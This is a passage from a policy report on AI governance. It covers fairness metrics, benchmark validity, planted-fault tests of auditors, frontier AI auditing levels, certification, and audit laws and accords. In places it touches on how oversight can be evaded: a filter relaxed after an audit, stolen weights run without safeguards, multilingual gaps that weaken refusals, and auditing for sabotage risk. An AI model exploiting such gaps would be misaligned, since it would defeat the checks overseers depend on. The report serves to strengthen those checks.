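In the first row, the difference is only two people. In the last row, the process almost certainly treats women and men differently, but the ratio is well above the threshold. Significance tests have the opposite weakness, because with enough applicants they will flag a difference too small to matter.

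Translating the rule into software also changed it. Watkins and colleagues point out that the original rule compares every group with the most successful one, while a common software version compares a minority with the majority. The two versions give different answers when a minority has the highest selection rate. The result also depends on which outcome the software counts. If a lender approves 96% of one group and 99% of another, the approval ratio is 0.97, which looks acceptable, but the lender refuses the first group four times as often.

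Checking one characteristic at a time can also hide disparities between subgroups, a problem researchers call fairness gerrymandering. For example, an employer with equal numbers of applicants from four groups could hire 50% of Black men, 30% of Black women, 30% of white men and 50% of white women. It would hire 40% of each race and 40% of each sex, so the ratio of hiring rates would be 1 for both race and sex. But the ratio between Black women and Black men would be 0.6.

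None of these calculations shows whether the employer is choosing well. Even a lottery would usually pass the four-fifths rule if enough people applied. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the question under civil rights law for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces American employment discrimination law.

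#### The case for a simple measure

Defenders of the ratio make weaker claims for it than the toolkits do. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) calls it a "rule of thumb" and treats a low ratio as a sign of possible discrimination, not proof of it. The paper applies the ratio to recruitment software trained on data in which men and women have equally good scores. This rules out one common objection, that a gap in selection reflects a gap in scores.

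Simple measures are also easy enough to run on every new version of a system, and regulators with few staff need some way to decide where to look. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) still treats a ratio below 0.80 as a failure. It describes such group measures as suitable for checking compliance but unable to explain any individual decision.

This is a good defence of using the ratio as a prompt to investigate, but it does not justify adjusting a model until the ratio reaches 0.8 and then declaring the model fair. The defence is even weaker outside American hiring, because the threshold has no particular legal or statistical meaning there. Kaye, quoted by VentureBeat, objects to using the rule "in contexts that have nothing to do with employment", but does not call it irrelevant.

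The rule's standing in American hiring is now also uncertain. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in a June 9, 2026 opinion that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Employers still have reasons to check their selection tools, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns that the opinion "isn't a free pass" to stop. If the EEOC rescinds the guidelines, fairness software around the world may keep using a threshold that the agency no longer endorses.

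### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

Fairness, reasoning ability and safety are hard to measure partly because nobody can observe them directly. Researchers have to choose something they can count, such as correct answers to a set of questions, and argue that it tracks the quality they care about. Construct validity is how well the measure tracks that quality.

Leaked questions and cheating both weaken a benchmark's construct validity, because a model can earn points without having the ability being tested. A benchmark may also be too narrow. *Technical AI Governance in Practice* describes benchmarks in six languages on which language models' performance varied considerably by language. It warns against governance rules that assume an ability shown in one language will carry over to others.

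An average score can hide uneven performance. If a test is 90% in English and 10% in another language, a chatbot that refuses 99% of dangerous requests in English but only 80% in the other language scores 97.1% overall. An attacker who speaks both languages will use the second, where the chatbot fails to refuse 20% of dangerous requests.

Evaluators can test a benchmark by changing something that should not matter, such as the wording or order of the questions, and checking whether the scores change. Kaye and Dixon cite a similar audit of two systems that predict job applicants' personalities. It found their measurements too unstable for either to count as a valid test, though stable measurements would not have proved that the systems measured personality.

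It is harder to check whether a score predicts behaviour in ordinary use, because this requires records of that use, which developers usually hold. Berman and colleagues note that a model's benchmark results may not predict how the larger system around it behaves.

### Why validation is scarce

Academic publishing favours usability studies over studies of a tool's real effects, which take much longer and probably earn little extra credit. Berman and colleagues describe a "usability trap", in which researchers run a usability experiment because they believe they need one to publish, even if it suits the tool badly. Funding is also short, and buyers rarely insist on evidence. Dixon told VentureBeat that there were "no established requirements for quality assurance or assessment". Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that some makers may also believe a careful design process is enough.

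A tool's error rate is difficult to measure without reference cases. The makers of a blood test can try it on samples from patients with a confirmed diagnosis, but auditors have few AI systems whose faults are fully known. For some properties, such as fairness, even the right answer is disputed, because a system can be fair by one definition and unfair by another.

Proving that a tool changes outcomes takes a large study. Suppose 20% of AI projects launch with a serious fairness fault, and a checklist would halve that to 10%. In a trial that assigned projects at random to use the checklist or not, the number needed in each group is roughly

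*n* = 7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196.

The 7.84 comes from the usual requirements of a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Few companies have almost 400 similar projects, and someone would also have to check each one for faults.

The tools and models may change before such a trial ends, while an experiment normally requires the thing being tested to stay the same. Developers keep updating fairness software, and a probe needs retraining for every new model. Results from last year's version are still useful if little has changed, but someone has to check this.

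Other fields face these difficulties too. Berman and colleagues point out that education researchers run trials even though pupils change classes, policies shift and teachers go on strike. The US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse reviews the quality of studies of teaching methods and publishes the results for schools. Berman and colleagues knew of no central collection of evaluations for responsible-AI tools.

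### Planted faults and other remedies

Researchers can create their own reference cases by planting a fault in a system and seeing whether auditors find it. They have done this to test sparse autoencoders and Anthropic's tool for describing activations. Anthropic's test compared AI agents with and without the tool, which matters because a skilled investigator might have found the fault anyway.

If researchers plant enough faults in a system, they can estimate how often auditors find them. If auditors find 14 of 20, the detection rate is 70%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. If the auditors also find seven faults that nobody planted, and these are as easy to detect as the planted ones, the system probably had about ten unplanted faults (7 / 0.7), so about three remain undiscovered.

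The main weakness of testing auditors on planted faults is the assumption that they would do as well on real ones. A fault that someone inserts on purpose may be more clear-cut than one that arises during ordinary training, and auditors search harder when they know there is something to find. Researchers can reduce this extra effort's effect on the results by including systems without a planted fault and not telling the auditors which is which. This also lets researchers estimate the false-alarm rate, provided someone checks that each alarm isn't a real fault.

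Planted faults can't show whether a tool changes what organisations do. When a randomised trial is impractical, researchers can compare changes over time. Suppose one company adopts an audit tool and its yearly complaints fall from 20 to 12, while complaints at a similar company without the tool fall from 18 to 15. The first company's complaints fell by eight and the second's by three, so the tool might account for the difference of five. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if complaints at both companies would have followed the same trend without the tool. With only one company in each group, the result would be weak evidence at best.

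Buyers can also demand evidence. Chile's 2022 rules for government purchases of AI call for an evaluation of the fairness metrics as well as the system. The public body is meant to work with the vendor but choose suitable metrics itself. This gives the public body a reason to ask whether a metric suits the decision, but it needs staff who can judge the answer.

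## Auditors, standards and accreditation

A valid test still needs competent people to run it, and outsiders have more reason to believe the result if those people don't work for the developer. This work is generally called assurance, which means measuring, checking and communicating whether people can trust an AI system for its purpose.

Developers assess their own models. Deployers, the companies and public bodies that build a model into their services, assess whether it suits their use. Specialist organisations such as SecureBio and METR examine other people's models, and so do public institutes such as Britain's AISI. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union have formed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) sets out good practice for outside testers.

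In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues define an audit as verifying a developer's safety and security claims, and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. Most outside testing in late 2025 was black-box, so it did not meet this definition.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, says that "where appropriate", third-party assessments can confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supply expertise that a company lacks. Taking part is mostly voluntary, so the developer usually decides when an assessment is appropriate.

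### From scope to report

The auditor and the developer first agree on which claims, risks and systems the audit will cover. A narrow scope can make a correct finding misleading. A developer's public chatbot may pass while an internal tool with wider permissions goes unexamined. The developer may relax a filter a week after the audit, so that customers no longer use the system the auditor examined. The customer interface may be secure while the stored weights are not, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call these abstraction errors and argue that auditors should examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

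The parties then agree on what the evaluators can access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper on evaluators who work inside a developer, recommends putting this in writing before the review starts, because a developer might otherwise restrict access once the evaluators find something worrying. The paper also covers security, the evaluators' independence and their legal protection. Security measures could include company laptops, activity logs and escorts. These protect the model, but a developer that controls the evaluators' notes can also influence what they write.

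Auditors should choose their own test methods rather than just approve the ones the company prefers. They can also write down their questions and pass marks before they see any results, which makes it harder to lower the pass marks afterwards.

The company then sees the draft findings. It can correct factual errors and supply evidence the auditors missed, and the auditors record its objections and their own replies. The final report gives the scope, anything the auditors left out and why, their conclusions and reasoning, and recommended fixes. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and publish a summary that the auditors have confirmed is fair.

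*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, proposes that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default, so that readers can judge a test's limits and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. Current practice is far from this. Most evaluations take place under confidential contracts, and developers sometimes do not name the outside evaluators in their published safety reports.

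### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show readers how much an auditor checked and how much they took on trust.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Most of what the company says |
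| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, logs and decision records, plus interviews across the company | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, including weights and training data, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and surprise inspections | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has a completely new way to cheat |

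An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion is useful, but it provides little information about the company's other systems, and the audit would not expose a deliberate lie by the company.

At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether staff follow the written rules. They still depend on sampling, so they can miss violations. Suppose a company made 1,000 decisions to release or change a model and skipped its own safety check in ten of them. An auditor who examines 50 decisions at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten. The auditor would have to examine about 260 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

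AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can, such as rival governments checking compliance with a treaty.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

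In January 2026, "Frontier AI Auditing" described AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the peak of current practice, and one of its few examples was METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its models. The paper projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year. METR and Redwood Research's later investigation at OpenAI involved unusually close access, but it lasted six days and concerned one incident, so it was not an AAL-2 audit of the company.

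The levels are sensible terms for describing audits, but they are not yet precise enough to grade audits reliably. The paper calls them "preliminary sketches", and two auditors could easily disagree about whether a particular audit reached AAL-2. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out evaluations, which gives them an interest in the growth of auditing.

### What the two highest levels lack

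The hardest problem is establishing whether a company has disclosed everything, because an auditor can verify every document it hands over and still not know what it held back. Counting the company's computing power can help, since secretly training a large model takes a lot of it, but the count has to be very accurate. If a company owns 100,000 AI chips and can account for 98% of their running time over a year, the missing 2% is about 17.5 million chip-hours, enough to run 10,000 chips for 73 days. Counting also misses dangerous acts that use almost no computing power, such as switching off a safeguard or carrying the weights out on a memory stick.

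Brundage and colleagues suggest rewarding whistleblowers to deal with acts like these. They also want cryptographic proof of how a developer trained each model, which would limit the unexplained computing an auditor has to worry about.

High assurance also requires continued monitoring, because a company can change a filter in seconds. The auditor needs to detect such changes and withdraw a finding when its assumptions no longer hold. One low-technology solution is to station auditors permanently inside the company, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants and the largest banks. A data diode, which lets information out of a data centre but not in, could also be used to report continuously that the chips are still running an audited model, without giving anyone a way to send them commands.

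Auditors stationed inside a company would see some of its secrets, whereas a data diode would release only a small amount of information agreed in advance. Zero-knowledge proofs could let auditors check more, because they let a company prove a statement about private data, for example that a model meets a fairness criterion, without revealing the data. Researchers have built such proofs for some properties, but they take too much computation for routine use on large models.

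Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. The late 2027 date looks much too early, because AAL-4 depends on trustworthy hardware and Ansari estimates that meters built into chips are more than five years from wide use. AAL-3 needs less new hardware, but cryptographic proof of training is also far from ready.

### Certifying a company and testing a model

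Companies can already have the way they manage AI certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international management-system standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, such as who is responsible for it, how staff assess risks, what records they keep and how they correct mistakes. A certifier reads the procedures, interviews staff and samples the records, but does not have to attack the company's models or look inside them.

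A certificate and a model test can therefore give opposite results without either being wrong. If a company's rules require a safety test before every release, records showing that it always ran the test are good evidence of an orderly process. But if the test is as weak as Google's simple probe was on long prompts, the company will still miss nearly every attack. A company with no procedures may release a model that happens to pass every test, but nobody could infer anything from that about its next model.

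Certifiers normally issue a certificate for three years, with yearly checks, and a developer may replace its main model several times in that period. Three years is reasonable for a judgement about management, but customers would be mistaken to read the certificate as a judgement about the model they are using.

Certifiers also need to be checked, usually by a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, which confirms that a certifier is competent before it assesses companies. Accounting firms have begun to offer certification. *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports on one American example.

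Auditors of frontier models had no accreditation programme when *Frontier AI Auditing* appeared. The paper's proposed programme would test basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, then add endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work under a lead auditor. This would let graduate students and professors take part, since many of the people with the right skills are at universities.

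#### European standards

For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the EU's AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has formally published a reference to a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. The Commission first set a deadline of April 2025 for the standards, which the standards bodies missed.

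Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can instead follow a Code of Practice, which provides for outside evaluators. The qualifications those evaluators need were still undecided in the summer of 2026. In its *Call for participants* (2026), published on June 12, the EU AI Office asked experts how independent and how well qualified an outside organisation should be. Under the code, evaluators should have "appropriate" access, but it doesn't explain what that means in practice. A developer and an evaluator can therefore both claim to follow the code and still disagree about what the evaluator may see.

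### AEF-1

Evaluators have proposed some minimum conditions of their own in AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the forum's public launch, describes the forum as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations. The standard covers the conditions under which an evaluator works, not the content of the tests.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) summarise four of AEF-1's conditions. An evaluator needs enough technical access at least to ask the model anything and ideally to inspect its internals. It needs enough computing power to repeat and vary its tests, and enough time to be thorough. It must also control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 also forbids payment that depends on the findings and requires evaluators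 to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

These conditions are modest, but current practice does not always meet them. Apollo Research and AISI had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cannot have left much time to repeat tests or explore. AEF-1 is most useful for exposing such limits, because a reader who knows how long the evaluators had, what they could see and what the developer stopped them from publishing can judge how far to trust the result.

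### The British market

Britain has the best-known official figures on the supply of AI assurance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British market. Their gross value added (the value of what they produce minus the goods and services they use up) was about £1.01 billion in 2024, an average of about £1.9 million per company.

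The roadmap also says the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country first removes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. Newspapers and vendors are likely to quote the number without that condition. Reaching it would take growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. The figure is better read as an estimate of the market's potential than as a forecast.

The count of 524 also does not show how many independent auditors Britain has. According to the roadmap, third-party providers make up a relatively small part of the market. Their main difficulties include a shortage of skills, poor access to information and uneven quality. These problems make each other worse. A buyer who cannot tell a good audit from a bad one will tend to choose the cheaper one, which leaves audit firms less money to train or hire experts. Even an expert cannot do a good audit if the developer withholds the necessary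 records.

Since September 2025, much of the visible progress on these problems has come from outside the British government. AEF-1 addresses access, the international network's document covers testing practice, and accreditation of certifiers helps with one kind of quality. None of them does much about skills. The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, ended in 2026, so its plans now depend on its successor.

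### When the audited company pays

The main objection to private auditing is that a company will choose and pay an auditor who gives it little trouble. The auditor wants to be hired again, so it checks that the right documents exist and writes a reassuring report. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples from financial auditing of what can happen when auditors depend heavily on a few large clients, and they note that conflicts of interest persisted after the United States tightened its rules.

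A bad audit scheme can do harm as well as waste money. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that such a scheme could overlook the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. Independent auditors would not have fixed that, because even an honest auditor can only assess what the law covers.

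Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to introduce. Auditors can publish the main terms of their contracts, their financial ties and any shares they hold in AI companies. This helps readers judge a report, but auditors still have the same incentive to please their clients.

A stricter safeguard is to limit the share of income an auditor gets from any one client. Other professions often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees as the point where independence is in doubt. An auditor whose clients all pay the same would need at least seven clients to stay below 15% and 11 to stay below 10%. Because several auditors would be competing for the few frontier developers, a specialist firm could meet such a limit only by doing a lot of other work. Brundage and colleagues accept that the threshold may have to be higher for AI.

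Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before they move between a developer and its auditor, are hard to impose because of the same shortage. Many of the people who understand frontier models have recently worked for, or own shares in, the companies that build them. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose barring anyone with a direct stake from leading an audit, but letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's supervision. They would also have lead auditors personally sign their findings, since a similar rule improved results in financial auditing.

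Changing who pays would deal with the problem more directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would start. An auditor could then criticise one company without losing its income. But the Forum belongs to the companies, so it should not also choose the auditors, who would then have to please the whole industry. Developers would also still control access, which would leave evaluators with the reason to go easy on them that Bak-Coleman described.

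The most ambitious safeguard is a body that oversees the auditors. The United States created one for financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, after the Enron scandal. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit organisation for AI, with standards that governments approve and the power to fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. To keep it independent, they would draw many of its board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and let several governments appoint and remove members.

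Such a body could have another team repeat some audits with the same access and compare the conclusions. Even if it picked only one audit in ten at random, a firm that did 20 audits a year would have an 88% chance of being checked at least once that year. This seems the best answer to the charge that audits are mere paperwork, because a firm that writes a reassuring report takes a risk if another team may redo the work. Repeat audits would also require legislation and enough auditors who are not already working for the same few companies, so they will probably take years to introduce.

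For now, auditors chosen and paid by the developer are still better than developers checking only themselves, provided there are strong disclosure rules. Self-certification has a poor record too, and Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example. But a clean report from such an auditor deserves less weight than a critical one, because an auditor who criticises the developer risks losing its business.

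### Where capacity is weakest

Not every country has people to do this work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, examined 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 31, 2026. It found that countries have made more progress in writing rules than in checking whether anyone follows them.

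| Capacity | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Independent verification and compliance review | More than 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Recognising each other's certificates and enforcing rules across borders | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
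| Controls on how organisations deploy AI | About a fifth |

The low figure for incident reporting is a problem for auditors as well as the public, because without records of what went wrong, auditors can't easily find out which faults their methods miss. The low figure for recognising certificates means that a company may have to repeat similar assessments in several countries, which takes up the time of scarce experts.

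High-income countries did better overall, especially in safety research and evaluation. The figures for poorer countries are much less certain because the sample included only three lower-middle-income and low-income countries. The study measured whether arrangements exist on paper or in public records, which is easier to show for countries that publish a lot. It did not test whether the arrangements work. The World Internet Conference itself warns against using the results to rank countries.

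Evaluators also need control over the infrastructure they use for testing. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by the international network of public institutes. They distinguish between deciding what to test and controlling the infrastructure, including computers, money and access to the model. African researchers often supplied data, languages and tasks, while outside institutions controlled the infrastructure. Projects that designed their own tests but depended on others for infrastructure achieved at most partial independence.

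For a 2025 joint test of AI agents, researchers from Kenya, the network's only African member, built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise and its main testing. Adan and colleagues found no public record that Kenya ran any of the models, though they may have missed some work, and they don't claim that Kenya could not have run the test itself. Still, an institute that cannot run a model when it chooses cannot repeat a result it doubts, or check the next version after the joint exercise ends.

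Free computing credits from a cloud company or developer reduce costs, but the provider can withdraw them. Adan and colleagues therefore consider a fixed-term grant more secure, even though that money also comes from outside.

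## What gives organisations a reason to adopt the tools

Even when a valid test and a competent auditor are available, someone has to pay for them. Developers buy chips and hire engineers without outside pressure because they keep most of the benefit. They have less reason to pay for governance tools, because much of the benefit goes to people whom a failure would have hurt.

### Who pays and who benefits

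Suppose a $500,000 audit cuts the chance of a serious incident over the next year from 2% to 1%. An incident would cost the developer $20 million and everyone else $200 million. The audit saves the developer $200,000 on average (0.01 × $20 million), which is $300,000 less than its price. It saves the developer and everyone else a combined $2.2 million on average, more than four times its price.

The developer's decision changes if it must compensate the people it harms, if skipping the audit brings a penalty of more than $300,000, or if a good report adds more than $300,000 to its profit. Laws, insurers and customers can each provide one of these reasons.

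Extra profit is an unreliable reason to adopt the tools because customers can't easily tell a careful audit from a superficial one. Suppose a superficial audit costs $100,000, a careful one costs more than $300,000, and both produce similar-looking reports. A developer would earn an extra $600,000 if customers knew its audit was careful, and nothing extra if they knew it was superficial. If half of all reports are superficial and customers can't tell which, a report is worth about $300,000, enough to pay for a superficial audit but not a careful one. Careful auditors then lose clients, superficial reports become more common, and the value of any report falls further. The economist George Akerlof described the same process in the used-car market.

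*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that auditors have a stake in a credible audit market because it protects those who do the job properly from cheaper rivals who don't.

Developers disclose a lot when disclosure helps them. Bucknall cites Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much developers reveal. On average, developers scored 89% for information on capabilities, 47% for risks, 31% for mitigations and 15% for impacts. Bucknall points out that developers may have no good way to measure impacts, and so little to report. This explains the low mitigations score less well, since a developer knows which safeguards it has installed.

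### The main pressures

By December 2026 several laws and agreements called for outside checks or other safeguards, but most left the methods open.

| Pressure | Whom it binds | What it requires | Tool or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A yearly outside audit from 2028 | An audit, by any method |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Companies that provide these models in the EU | Compliance with the AI Act, which the European Commission can now enforce | Mostly outcomes |
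| EU rules on high-risk uses | Mainly companies that provide systems for hiring, credit, education and similar uses | Safeguards from December 2027 or August 2028 | Outcomes, with details in technical standards |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and board oversight | An auditor or evaluator, by any method |
| Insurance and procurement | Companies that want the policy or the contract | Whatever the insurer or buyer specifies | Either |

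### Audit laws in the American states

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement covers developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, and California and New York law had no similar requirement (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

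The auditor checks compliance. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, large developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of the company's own use of its models. Developers must also publish a report before releasing a new or substantially changed model, and must report serious safety incidents.

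Earlier laws mostly relied on developers' own documents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as part of a shift to independent verification. This is an advance, but each developer writes its own framework, so it can still pass its audit with weak tests.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the example above, a developer gains $300,000 by skipping its audit, so a penalty near the maximum would deter it. A skipped audit is also hard to hide, because the act includes rules on publishing audit results.

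A superficial audit is harder to punish. The developer saves $400,000 in fees and loses $200,000 of expected protection, for a net gain of $200,000. A $1 million fine removes that gain only if the chance of punishment is at least 20%, and punishing anyone would require some agreement on what an adequate audit is.

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new California laws. SB 813 requires a state agency to bring together working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verifiers. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. Virginia told a legislative commission to study licensing auditors and recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on the Illinois and California measures,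 so its article is more reliable on what they contain than on how well they will work.

Illinois creates demand for audits by requiring them, while California regulates who may supply them. Many large developers have their headquarters in California, so its register of auditors may cover many of the audits Illinois requires. But a register helps buyers only if auditors must show some proof of competence to join it.

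### Federal proposals

No federal law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. An executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 set up a process for the government to examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reports that participation is voluntary. A developer in a close race may not want to wait a month, although an early warning could save it from releasing a model it would later have to withdraw.

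Congress is considering stronger measures. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reviews federal, state and industry proposals. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major federal proposals in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and another would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None had become law by early December.

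A government evaluator would avoid the problem of developers choosing and paying their own examiners, but it would still need a good test. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which favours outside assessment, says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

### European powers and postponed duties

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over general-purpose models, which include large language models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported in August 2026 that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, roughly a hundred times the maximum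 penalty in Illinois.

These powers give developers a strong reason to comply but do not show them exactly how. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the Commission had not yet asked for technical standards on general-purpose models. It points developers to the voluntary Code of Practice instead. Following the code is practical evidence of good faith, but it doesn't carry the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard.

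In 2026, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed the duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of these systems, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. The rules for these uses now apply from December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. Rules for AI inside products that already have safety regulations, such as medical devices and machinery, apply from August 2, 2028.

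One reason for the delay was that the standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed their first deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published the first standard, which covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. They were still working on the rest, including how to test a system's accuracy and robustness.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment delayed its requirements without fixing this. Someone who supports the original duties could object that the delay leaves job applicants and borrowers without the new protections for longer. The delay also gives companies that bought testing tools for August 2026 less reason to use them, and suppliers have lost more than a year of sales they might have counted on.

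### The White House Accord

Six companies have promised outside audits without waiting for a law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are parties to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft are not. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the two-page text, which has four layers:

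1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
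4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all these groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

The text had no dates, so the administration agreed on some with the companies on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for completing an audit.

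This order is awkward because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any standards for the auditor to check. The auditor might use the month to comment on the draft standards, but it would then be judging controls it had helped to design.

The auditor's job is also unclear. Under the September text, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that the companies would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring is continuous and needs regular access to the model, while an assessment of controls could be a single visit. Companies could therefore meet the December deadline with contracts for very different amounts of work.

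Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the Accord for not defining who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the auditors' work. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from such rules, but the criticism is correct. Without an agreed minimum, a developer that pays for a careful audit cannot easily show customers that its audit was more thorough than its rivals'.

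The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. It still creates some pressure, because six rivals have made the same promise with the same deadlines. Journalists and customers can easily see which companies have no auditor by January, though they will find it much harder to tell whether an auditor did a good job.

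The text also mentions that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Because lawmakers often copy existing practice, companies that expect such laws have an incentive to build reasonable systems now and to keep them cheap.

### Insurers and customers

An insurer that covers a company's AI failures has a financial reason to want them prevented. Suppose a policy covers a $10 million loss that has a 4% chance of happening each year, so the insurer expects to pay $400,000 a year. If testing halves the chance, the expected payout falls by $200,000, and the insurer could cut the premium by up to that much. The company would then pay for any test that cost less than the discount. No government has to specify the test, and the insurer loses money if it gives a discount for a useless one.

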